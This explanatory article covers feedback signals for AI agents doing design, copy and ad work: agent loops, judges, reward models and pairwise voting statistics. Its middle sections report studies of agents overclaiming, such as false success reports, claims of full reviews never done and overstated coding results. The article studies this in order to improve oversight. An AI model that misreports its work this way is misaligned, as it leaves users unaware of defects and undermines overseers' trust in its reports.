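# Reward and judgement signals for AI agents that optimise design, copy and advertising

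## What it means for an agent to optimise a matter of taste

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Many agents write software, while others design web pages, write sales copy or produce advertisements. An agent can write many versions of a headline, but no mechanical test can currently determine whether any of them is good. A goal that can't be tested mechanically is a subjective target. Some other source of judgement has to replace the test, and the agent's work will tend towards whatever that source rewards.

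The owner of a small online shop that sells handmade mugs might ask an agent to improve its landing page, where most visitors arrive. The page has a headline, a photograph, a paragraph of copy and a button. Two in every hundred visitors buy something, so the page's conversion rate (the share of visitors who take the wanted action) is 2%.

### The agent loop

The agent works in a cycle, the agent loop:

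1. Produce. The generator, meaning the model that writes and revises the work, makes a new version of the page, say with a shorter headline and a larger photograph.
2. Judge. A person, a program or a model returns a verdict on that version: a score, a choice between it and the old page, or a written comment. A count of purchases can serve too.
3. Revise or discard. The generator builds on the new version, or drops it and goes back to the previous one.
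4. Stop. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, when the budget runs out, when scores level off, or when the agent declares the page finished.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built such a loop for web pages. A generator agent wrote a page from a user's prompt. A separate evaluator agent opened the page in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design if scores were trending well, or switched to a different aesthetic if they were not. A full run took 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

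The loop is much simpler when results can be measured with a number. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a setup with one file the agent may change, one metric that can be tested objectively, and a time limit for each experiment, with a stopping rule in the written instructions. The agent edits the code, trains the small model for about five minutes and measures how well it predicts text. According to VentureBeat, the agent keeps the change if the result improves and reverts it otherwise.

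Karpathy claimed that agents could do this for any metric "reasonably efficient to evaluate". The shop owner can measure her conversion rate, but each measurement needs real visitors and probably takes weeks. She also wants a page that suits the mugs and that she is happy to put her name to, and she has no metric for that.

Code and mathematics are the standard contrast to matters of taste, because a program can check the work. A programmer can write a test that compares a function's output with the right answer, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each line of a formal proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, defines a verifiable reward as one that a program can check, and contrasts it with a learned model that only approximates the judgement. Tests can miss bugs, and a program that passes them all may still be hard to read, but the verdict is the same whoever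 runs the test. Expert writing has no such checker, so *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes to learn a reward for it instead. Writing can be hard to check even when opinions don't differ. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, observes that some writing tasks impose several requirements at once, which a simple right-or-wrong match cannot separate. The shop's copy, for example, has to be accurate, short, persuasive and in the owner's voice.

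### Three things "subjective" can mean

When people call design, copy or advertising subjective, they may be referring to private taste, a shared professional standard or an outcome that arrives late. An optimisation loop needs a different signal for each. Philosophers have long made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) separates liking Canary wine, where nobody is mistaken, from judgements of beauty, which rest on a feeling but are put forward as correct. It distinguishes both from ordinary judgements of fact.

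In matters of private taste, people can differ without anyone being wrong. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives the example of a reader who might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and holds that no standard can decide between such preferences. The same applies if the shop owner likes dark green and her business partner likes terracotta. The agent can only ask the person whose taste the page has to suit. Polling a thousand strangers would find a popular colour, which may not be the one that person prefers.

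Under a shared professional standard, by contrast, some verdicts are better than others. Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet Ogilby as Milton's equal. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense and delicate perception, are practised and used to comparing works, and are free of prejudice. Web design has something like this standard. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) points out that experienced designers agree on many failures, including weak hierarchy (nothing on the page stands out as most important), cramped spacing and inconsistent components. A program can compute some of these from the finished page. Others need judgement, though they can be split into narrower questions, and some show up only when a designer compares two pages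 side by side.

Many aestheticians think that no one could write the whole standard down and turn it into a test. They hold that no interesting law leads from an object's plain features, such as its shapes and colours, to its beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that a judgement can still be correct without a rule from which to deduce it. So a checklist for the shop page will probably always leave something out, and a good designer's objection deserves more weight than a passer-by's.

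The late outcome, whether the new page sells more mugs, is a matter of fact, but nobody can know it before visitors have seen the page. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one detects leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as fine had the barrel stayed full, though they would have had a harder time proving it. Sales figures can confirm a judgement about the shop page in the same way, within limits. The key proved that the men had tasted leather and iron, but not that the wine was good. Similarly, sales can show that one page sold more without showing that it was better designed or more honest.

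Text contrast, a poem and an advertisement put these distinctions to work.

Contrast between text and background is computable. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, sets the threshold in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*: at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text. The ratio is

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula for L. For all but the darkest greys it reduces to ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, with v the grey's value between 0 and 255. Suppose the mug shop prints its prices in a fashionable pale grey, v = 153, on white. L2 is then about 0.319, the ratio is 1.05 / 0.369, or roughly 2.85, and the prices fail. At v = 118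 the ratio is 4.54 and they pass. At v = 119 it is 4.48 and they fail again, since W3C allows no rounding up.

That calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though its threshold takes people's needs into account. W3C started from a 3:1 minimum for normal sight and multiplied it by 1.5 to allow for moderately weak vision. The ratio is still a proxy for readability. W3C warns that a browser may draw a very thin font much fainter than its nominal colour, so text can meet the threshold and still be hard to read.

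A poem is at the other end. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), imagined a listener who dislikes a poem and covers his ears when told that it obeys every rule of the famous critics. A hundred voices praising the poem would not prove its beauty to him either. At most, their disagreement might reasonably make him doubt his own judgement. Hume gives the critics more authority, because he takes their joint verdict to be the standard of taste. An agent that writes verse does not need to settle this dispute, since practised readers are worth consulting on either account. Neither account supplies a program that could judge the poem.

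An advertisement can read like a short poem, but it has a purpose, so its success can eventually be measured. Suppose the shop advertises its mugs on Facebook. A week later it has a click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) contrast advertising text, which has such a measure, with open-ended dialogue and creative writing, whose quality is hard to quantify. They acknowledge in a footnote that advertisers want purchases rather than clicks, but they used CTR because purchases are so sparse that their rate is very noisy.

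The shop's landing page involves all of these. Its contrast can be calculated, its layout can be judged against a professional standard, its colours are partly up to the owner, and its sales are known only later.

### Signals and their sources

A signal is any score, choice, comment or measured behaviour that gives the loop information about how good a version is. The target is what the owner wants, here a page that she likes and that sells more mugs. A proxy is a signal used in place of the target, which it tracks imperfectly. Clicks on the shop's button are a proxy for sales, but a button labelled "Free mug" would get many clicks from people who don't intend to buy.

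An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or criticises work. It might receive a screenshot of the shop page and return 7 out of 10 with a paragraph of reasons. It often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. A rubric for the shop page might give three points if the headline makes clear what the shop sells and two if the price is visible without scrolling.

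A reward model also returns a score, but people have trained it specifically for scoring, using past preferences or results. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the usual method, in which human labellers mark which of two answers they prefer and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. A reward model trained on thousands of earlier shop pages and their sales could score a new page before any customer visits it.

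In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the old shop page and the new one and picks the better one. Neither page gets its own score, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that this makes such verdicts awkward to use as training rewards. To give each version a score, Choubey and colleagues compare versions within a group and use the share of comparisons each one wins.

All of these verdicts start from one of four sources. The entries below are rough, and assume a shop with modest traffic.

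| Source | Speed | Cost | Noise | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Seconds | Little beyond the run itself | Some variation between attempts; a blind spot can recur every time | Its own text and code, and the finished page if it has a browser |
| Voters | Hours to days | Payment or goodwill for each vote | People disagree, so a single vote means little | Usually two or more versions side by side, with no money at stake |
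| Customers | Days to weeks | Traffic, and lost sales if the new version is worse | High: at 2%, 1,000 visitors bring about 20 sales, give or take four or so by chance | One version each, in real use; the shop records what they do and not why |
| An LLM judge | Seconds, or minutes if it operates the live page | Small fee per verdict | Some variation between repeated calls; errors may be systematic | Text, code, a screenshot or the live page, but no purchase |

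Votes and purchases both come from people, but they measure different things. A voter has been asked to compare two designs, while a customer sees one page, decides whether to buy a mug, and may never notice the typeface.

### Within a run and in training

A signal can act in two places. One is within a run, where the model stays fixed and the signal only affects which versions the agent keeps. The agent might write eight headlines and keep the one with the highest score, or it might read a comment ("the button is hard to find") and move the button. An agent with no outside signal is like the young poet Kant describes, who stays convinced that his verses are good, whatever the public and his friends say, until practice sharpens his judgement. But a fixed model's judgement doesn't improve from one shop's page to the next.

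In training, the signal changes the model, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Suppose the model writes four headlines for the mug shop and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.5. It makes headlines like the one that scored 0.8 more likely and headlines like the one that scored 0.2 less likely, while the middle two have almost no effect. If all four had received the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from them. Training repeats this process over many requests.

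The work at Meta, Facebook's owner, shows how a slow signal can get into this process. Jiang and colleagues collected past advertisements in which the advertiser had varied only the text, marked the version with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs. The language model then wrote new advertisements and learned to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length)

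where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The drift penalty holds the model close to the way it wrote before. The length penalty is there because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. Jiang and colleagues place their method somewhere between training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards, since each user who clicks or scrolls past is in effect casting a small vote.

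A single system can give an agent feedback during a task and also score the result for training. The web-design agent that Choubey and colleagues trained has up to 20 turns to edit a page, during which it can request a text report of how the page renders. The report covers heading sizes, the layout of each section and elements that overflow the screen, but doesn't rate the page. Hidden graders score the result only after the agent submits it, and that score is used in training.

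A poor signal does more harm in training than in a single run, where it produces one poor page that the shop's owner can refuse. A model trained on that signal can repeat the fault in pages for every later shop. Training also needs far more judgements than a single run, many thousands of them, mostly on drafts that no customer will ever see. Customers cannot judge those drafts directly, so training uses their behaviour indirectly, through a reward model that predicts what they would have clicked.

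## When the agent judges its own work and declares it finished

The quickest and cheapest judge in an agent loop is the agent itself. After rewriting the mug shop's landing page, an agent can take a screenshot, conclude that the page is clear and attractive, and tell the owner that it is done. If nobody else checks the page, this is self-declared completion, meaning that the agent alone has decided its work is finished and good enough.

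### Four ways to get the ending wrong

The agent can go wrong here in four ways, which need different remedies:

- Stopping too early. The agent rewrites the headline, leaves the old photograph and a broken button in place, and ends the run.
- Misjudging quality. The agent does everything the owner asked for, but rates a cluttered page as elegant.
- Overclaiming. The agent reports more success or completeness than its work shows. It might write that it tested the page on a phone-sized screen when it never opened one.
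- Failing to stop. The page was good after round three, but the agent carries on to round twelve, which costs money and may make the page worse.

A benchmark that records only success or failure can't distinguish these. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates some of them by scoring the agent's work and its final report separately. The agents act in simulated houses, on tasks such as turning on a lamp. An agent sees only the view from its own position, gets no signal that an action has worked, and has to end with a report such as "success", "fail" or "on". A program then compares the report with the true state of the house. The score W is the share of episodes that end with the house in the required state, and the score B is the share in which the agent also reports this correctly.

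Two of the 20 models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of the 1,000 episodes. But Doubao's B was 37.1% and InternVL's only 17.4%. InternVL's main fault was failing to stop. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it had reached the goal, it never reported and ran out of steps, mostly moving around the house. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, instead made false reports in 69.9% of its episodes. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. The experiment can't show whether the model misread the room or reported success to end the episode.

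The researchers also told the agents when something blocked their path or was out of reach. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's W by 13.9 percentage points and its B by 13.0. InternVL also ran into far fewer obstacles, but its B rose by only 1.5 points. So helping an agent do its work doesn't necessarily help it end the work properly.

### The argument against trusting the agent's verdict

For design, copy and advertising, the argument runs:

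1. The agent stops when its own verdict is favourable.
2. That verdict leans positive, so the agent approves a good deal of bad work.
3. In work that depends on taste, nothing contradicts the verdict.
4. So the user receives bad work along with a confident report that it is good.

Most of the evidence comes from code, file reviews and simulated robots, because researchers can check the answers there. Applying it to a landing page is an inference.

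Agents don't always stop when their own tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents and scored the code at each step with tests the agents never saw. The open model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its own tests first passed. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 66% in another. Most of the extra work was more testing and tidying up. In the first harness, 80–87% of these runs ended with the same code that the agent already had.

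Judging and stopping seem to be partly separate abilities. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that small models searching for information recognised useless results but, with one partial exception, did not stop searching because of them. The agent decides when to stop if the owner lets it work until it says it has finished. Otherwise, a fixed number of rounds or a spending limit can end the run, whatever the agent's opinion of the page.

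### How far the verdict leans

In coding, models greatly overestimate how often their own work succeeds. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult software tasks to three models, then asked a fresh agent built on the same model to estimate the chance that the finished code worked. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against a true success rate of 35%; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%.

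The estimates also barely distinguished good work from bad. Given one piece of code that worked and one that didn't, the reviewing agent rated the working one higher only 51–58% of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would give 50%. This is a worse problem than optimism, because an owner can correct for a generous judge by setting a higher pass mark, but that won't help if good and bad work get the same scores.

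Newer models did better on a different kind of task. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. They had three attempts at each of 25 tasks, such as grasping and stacking objects. An agent ended an attempt by calling a function named "done", which recorded whether it claimed success, and a hidden program checked the result. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts.

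| Agent | Successful attempts | False success claims among failed attempts | Success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex | 55 of 75 | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness | 37 of 75 | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code | 34 of 75 | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

These verdicts also lean positive. The three agents claimed success in 27 of their 99 failed attempts, but claimed failure in only 2 of their 126 successful ones. The percentages in the third column make the agents look a little better than they were, because 32 of the failed attempts hit a limit before the agent made any claim. When Opus 5 gave a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong nearly half the time. Its verdicts were still useful, since 73% of the attempts it called successful had succeeded,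 compared with just under half of all its attempts.

Open-ended data analysis is closer to design, because there are many reasonable ways to do it. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often repeating an analysis would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual results was 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the data contained no real effect, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

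There is little direct evidence on creative work, and it is mixed. Anthropic noticed that agents praise their own mediocre designs, and language-model judges often prefer text that a model wrote. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored stories by people and by language models. It gave every model-written story full marks on several dimensions, including originality and creativity, and its scores differed significantly from human scores on all eleven dimensions. An agent with this judge would probably stop at its first draft, since no revision could score higher on those dimensions.

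*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found the opposite fault in a judge, which was too strict. A plot had to score at least 4 for both logic and originality to count as creative. Only 3 of 300 plots passed, although half of the 300 belonged to the creative group. The model's scores correlated only weakly with human reviewers' scores (0.159). An agent that relied on this judge would hardly ever stop. Neither experiment had an agent decide whether its own draft was finished, so they test the premise only indirectly. They suggest that in creative work, whether a judge is too lenient or too strict depends on the model, the instructions and the pass mark.

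### What the agent tells the user

The user usually learns of the agent's verdict from its final report, which can add a further error by overclaiming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaiming with a test suite called OverclaimBench. The researchers asked agents to review collections of files, for example to audit the code of a billing service or to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief. They ran twelve models on five such tasks, 20 times each, except that one model refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

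By this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. Agents that had read under a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

These false claims would have left users unaware of missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users had a reason to look again.

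These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers chose large, nested collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training contributes, because a grader that sees only the final report may score a convincing claim of completeness higher than an honest admission of a gap. They did not test this explanation.

Two studies of real coding sessions found the same behaviour outside the laboratory. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This figure excludes false reports that developers missed or fixed without comment. Developers corrected their agents less often over time, but misreporting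 made up a growing share of the remaining episodes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. Because every case began with a user's challenge, this result shows what kind of false claim users catch, but not how often agents make them. To estimate that, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%). The study is not independent of Tang and colleagues' work, because the challenged cases came from their collection.

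Some of the false claims were about what appears on a page. One agent, assigned to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu, reported "All changes are in place" after the code compiled, but the controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. Another agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. The mug shop's owner could receive a report like this about her own page and check it by opening the page.

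### Whether anything contradicts it

In software, something usually contradicts a false claim. In one case described by Yang, He and colleagues, an agent reported that it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The user is usually the one who notices. Tang and colleagues could see how the problem was resolved in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted.

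*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) describes a design agent with an automatic verifier that runs once the agent has delivered everything. The verifier looks for structural problems, such as unconnected workflow steps, and compares the work with the success criteria. Visual critique is optional and runs only if the agent calls it. A dull layout produces no error message, so an agent that judges it good enough can finish without requesting a critique.

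Even in matters of taste, a program can catch faults such as low contrast, and the owner can reject a page she doesn't like, whatever the agent's report claims. She is a weaker check on professional standards, since she may feel that the page is wrong without being able to say why. She also sees only the version that the agent chose to hand over, after the run has ended. The premise that nothing contradicts the agent on taste therefore holds for much of what happens inside the loop, but less so once a person sees the result.

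### Will stronger models fix this?

Stronger models may judge their own work better. The robot tasks support this to some extent, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded most often and made the fewest false claims. In the simulated houses, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest W of the ten main models, and its B was only 1.3 points lower. But Astra ran in a different harness from Opus 5, so Lyu and colleagues compared whole systems, not just models.

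By contrast, OverclaimBench found that within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no less likely to mislead the user once they had left files unread. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had tried to stop an earlier model, o3, from making false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

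A stronger model does help, because it has fewer failures to misreport. Astra made 3 false success claims in 75 attempts, while Opus 5 made 13 in one harness and 11 in the other. A better model may well produce fewer bad pages in design too, but it is less clear that it would judge the remaining bad pages more accurately. An agent can see from a camera image that a stack of blocks has fallen over, but it can't settle whether a headline is tired just by looking at the page.

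### The case for letting the agent revise

An agent can improve its work by revising it and still be a poor judge of when to stop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites a gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks for Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output two to four times. It also cites 2024 research which found that language models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. Both findings can be true, because a model may notice that a paragraph is too long and shorten it, but miss a false promise in the same paragraph.

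*ACE* (2026) describes an agent that edits presentation slides and a critic that scores the result. If the score is below 4, the critic's comments become the agent's next instruction, for up to three rounds. In one case the agent had to copy the layout of the first slide to eight others. The critic gave the first attempt a 3 because of faults anyone could see, with old footers left in place and some content that didn't fit. The agent removed the footers, refitted the content and got a 4. The system can also go back to an earlier version when the critic's score falls, which removed the cases where revision had made the slides worse. *LLM Review* (2026) separates critique from writing further by having models review one another's stories blind and then revise independently, partly so that the stories don't become too alike.

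The wording of the question also affects how an agent judges its own work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failing work that it confidently passed fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad code. For the other two models, it fell further for bad code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The shop's owner might likewise get a more useful review by asking the agent to list what a demanding designer would object to, rather than asking whether the page is good.

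Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how often the work changes and on how often the changes help. Yang, Xue and colleagues express what is lost by stopping a group of runs early as a product:

loss = r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that a stopping rule cuts short, u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have gone on to change its work, and δ is the number of repairs minus the number of breakages, per changed run. Suppose a rule stops half of all runs, the agent would have changed its work in 40% of the stopped runs, and 15% of those changes would have repaired the work while 5% would have broken it. The loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two successes in every hundred runs. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative, so stopping early improved its results overall.

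Measuring the first two quantities takes only a record of the runs, but the researchers needed hidden tests to measure δ. A design loop has no such tests, so without an outside judge, the shop's owner can see that the agent changed the page in round six but can't tell whether the change fixed the page or broke it.

### What an independent judge adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much an outside judge can add. In this example, half of 1,000 drafts of the shop's page are good. The agent declares 95% of the good drafts and 60% of the bad ones finished, which is 475 good drafts and 300 bad ones. So 61% of the "finished" drafts (475 out of 775) are good, only a little better than the 50% the owner would get by picking drafts at random.

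An independent judge then reviews those 775 drafts and passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 380 good drafts and 60 bad ones, so 86% of the drafts that pass both checks are good. The judge also rejects 95 good drafts, which is a modest loss if the agent can easily write more.

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Each judge multiplies the odds that a draft is good by its pass rate for good drafts divided by its pass rate for bad ones:

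1 × (95 / 60) × (80 / 20) ≈ 6.3

Odds of 6.3 to 1 are a probability of 86%. This result depends heavily on the 1 at the front, which represents the even split between good and bad drafts. If only 200 of the 1,000 drafts were good, 28% of the agent's "finished" drafts would be good, and the independent judge would raise this only to 61%.

The multiplication also assumes that the judge is no more likely to pass a bad draft the agent approved than any other bad draft. This may well be false if both are language models trained on similar material. Both might approve the same smooth, generic headline, for example. Suppose the judge would still pass 100 of the original 500 bad drafts, or 20%, but all 100 are among the 300 the agent approved. The judge then passes a third of the bad drafts that reach it. That leaves 380 good drafts and 100 bad ones, so the share of good drafts is 79% instead of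 86%. If the judge passes exactly the same drafts as the agent, it adds no information and the share stays at 61%.

Models seem to share mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues also asked their three models, each from a different company, to predict success before any work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. When asked instead to look for bugs in the finished code, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those unanimous predictions were right.

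## Human votes as a signal

People can provide an outside judgement of an agent's work, and they are less likely than a second language model to share the agent's blind spots. The usual method is pairwise comparison. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) prefer it to absolute ratings in *UI-Bench* because designers interpret rating scales differently. One designer may give a page 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, even when both would pick it over the alternative.

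A vote only shows which of two versions a voter preferred. If an agent has made eight versions of the mug shop's page, there are 28 possible pairs, and the votes may conflict, so the loop needs a way to turn the votes into one score per version.

### From votes to a ranking

The standard way is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each version a positive number, its strength s, and assumes that

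P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If page A has strength 3 and page B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four. Strengths of 6 and 2 would give the same prediction, because only the ratio matters.

In practice the votes are known and the strengths are not, so a program works backwards. It starts with every strength at 1 and then updates each one repeatedly:

new strength = total wins / sum over opponents of (votes between the two / sum of their strengths)

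Suppose page A beats page B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats page C in 64 of another 100. The first pass gives A a strength of 64 / (100/2) = 1.28, B 100 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1, and C 36 / (100/2) = 0.72. After more passes the strengths settle in the ratio 1.78 : 1 : 0.56. The model predicts that A would beat C in 76% of votes, although nobody has compared them. This saves a lot of votes, but it assumes that a single number describes each page. The prediction could be badly wrong if voters prefer A to B for its headline and B to C for its photograph, but like C's colours better than A's.

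Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, with the formula rating = 400 × log10(s). The chance of winning then depends on the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%. Page A is therefore 100 points ahead of page B in the example. Even with a lead that sounds large, a page can lose more than a third of the votes.

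Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models, which predict a strength from the page itself. Clicks can take the place of deliberate votes, as they did when Meta's researchers built their preference pairs.

### A public crowd and a panel of experts

DesignArena's *Methodology* describes a public website that ranks AI models by their design work. A visitor types a request, and four randomly chosen models each produce a design, with their names hidden. The visitor votes on two pairs, then compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. A fifth, tie-breaking vote completes the ranking from first to fourth. The site counts all votes equally, without filtering, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to turn them into ratings.

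The site's main charts leave out models with fewer than 50 comparisons, and it usually marks results as preliminary until a model has 200. Both thresholds are low. If a model wins half of its 50 votes against equally strong opponents, its win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or roughly 100 Elo points. With 200 votes, the margin is still about 7 percentage points, or 48 Elo points.

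UI-Bench used experts instead. Jung and colleagues gave 30 briefs to ten tools that build websites from text, and invited 194 designers, developers and researchers to compare the results in pairs. The experts didn't know which tool had made which site, the left-right order was random, and they had to view each page in full before voting. They answered one question, with no option to call a tie: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Jung and colleagues chose this wording to draw on professional standards rather than personal taste.

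The study collected 4,075 comparisons and ranked the tools with TrueSkill, a relative of Bradley-Terry that keeps an explicit uncertainty for each rating. Every tool started at 25 on each brief, and its final score was its average over the 30 briefs. The leader, Orchids, scored 30.12 and won 67.5% of its comparisons, while Replit came last with 20.95 and 38.9%. But Orchids's 95% interval (26.61 to 33.55) overlapped with those of seven of the other nine tools, and each pair of tools received only about 91 votes on average. The comparison with second-placed Figma Make is also weakened because Figma Make accepted only 500 characters and so received shortened briefs.

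Much larger collections of votes can also leave the top of a ranking unsettled. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. On Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots' answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. In both of those votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On Webdev Arena, a similar site for web pages, changing the winner required removing 18 of 10,501 votes.

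This is a worst-case test because the researchers chose which votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The same test reversed the top two teams in a record of 109,892 NBA games by removing 17 of them, so the main cause is probably that the top two are very close, rather than careless voting. For the shop's page, a lead of a few points between two versions is best treated as a tie.

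### What twenty rounds of votes would cost

How many votes a loop needs depends on how small a preference it has to detect. The usual standard has two parts. When people have no preference, the test should report one only 5% of the time (5% significance). When they do have a preference of the chosen size, the test should detect it 80% of the time (80% power). To distinguish a true preference p from an even split, the number of votes is approximately

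n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For p = 0.55 this gives (1.398 / 0.05)², or about 780.

| Share preferring the new version | Gap in Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 64% | 100 | 98 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

Most single revisions of a page are small. If the agent changes the mug shop's headline in one round and the button in the next, a 55% preference for the new version in each round would be a respectable gain. Testing twenty such rounds at 780 votes each would take 15,600 votes.

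*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) paid designers $15.55 an hour for 600 comparisons, which took about 90 minutes. At that rate a vote costs nearly 4 cents, so the twenty rounds would cost about $600 and take 39 hours of voting. The true cost would be higher, because the owner has to recruit the voters and a web page takes longer to look over than the phone screens in *DesignPref*. Each round needs 780 different people, since one person voting repeatedly on the same pair adds little information, but the same panel can vote in every round. If each round of voting takes a day, the loop runs for nearly three weeks, while the agent needs only seconds or minutes for each revision.

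Even then, the loop would miss one in five of the real 55% improvements. If none of the twenty revisions made a difference, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed as an improvement. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by twenty to correct for this raises the requirement to about 1,490 votes a round.

Testing every fifth revision instead of every one would take far fewer votes. If five revisions in a row each earn a 55% preference over the version before, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the fifth would beat the starting page in 73% of votes, because the strength ratios multiply: (0.55 / 0.45)^5 ≈ 2.7. Detecting a 73% preference takes about 34 votes, so four checks over the twenty rounds would need fewer than 140. But the agent would no longer know which revisions had helped, and a harmful change could go unnoticed among four good ones. The owner would also be relying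 on the agent, or on a cheaper judge, to choose sensible changes between votes.

### What disagreement can reveal

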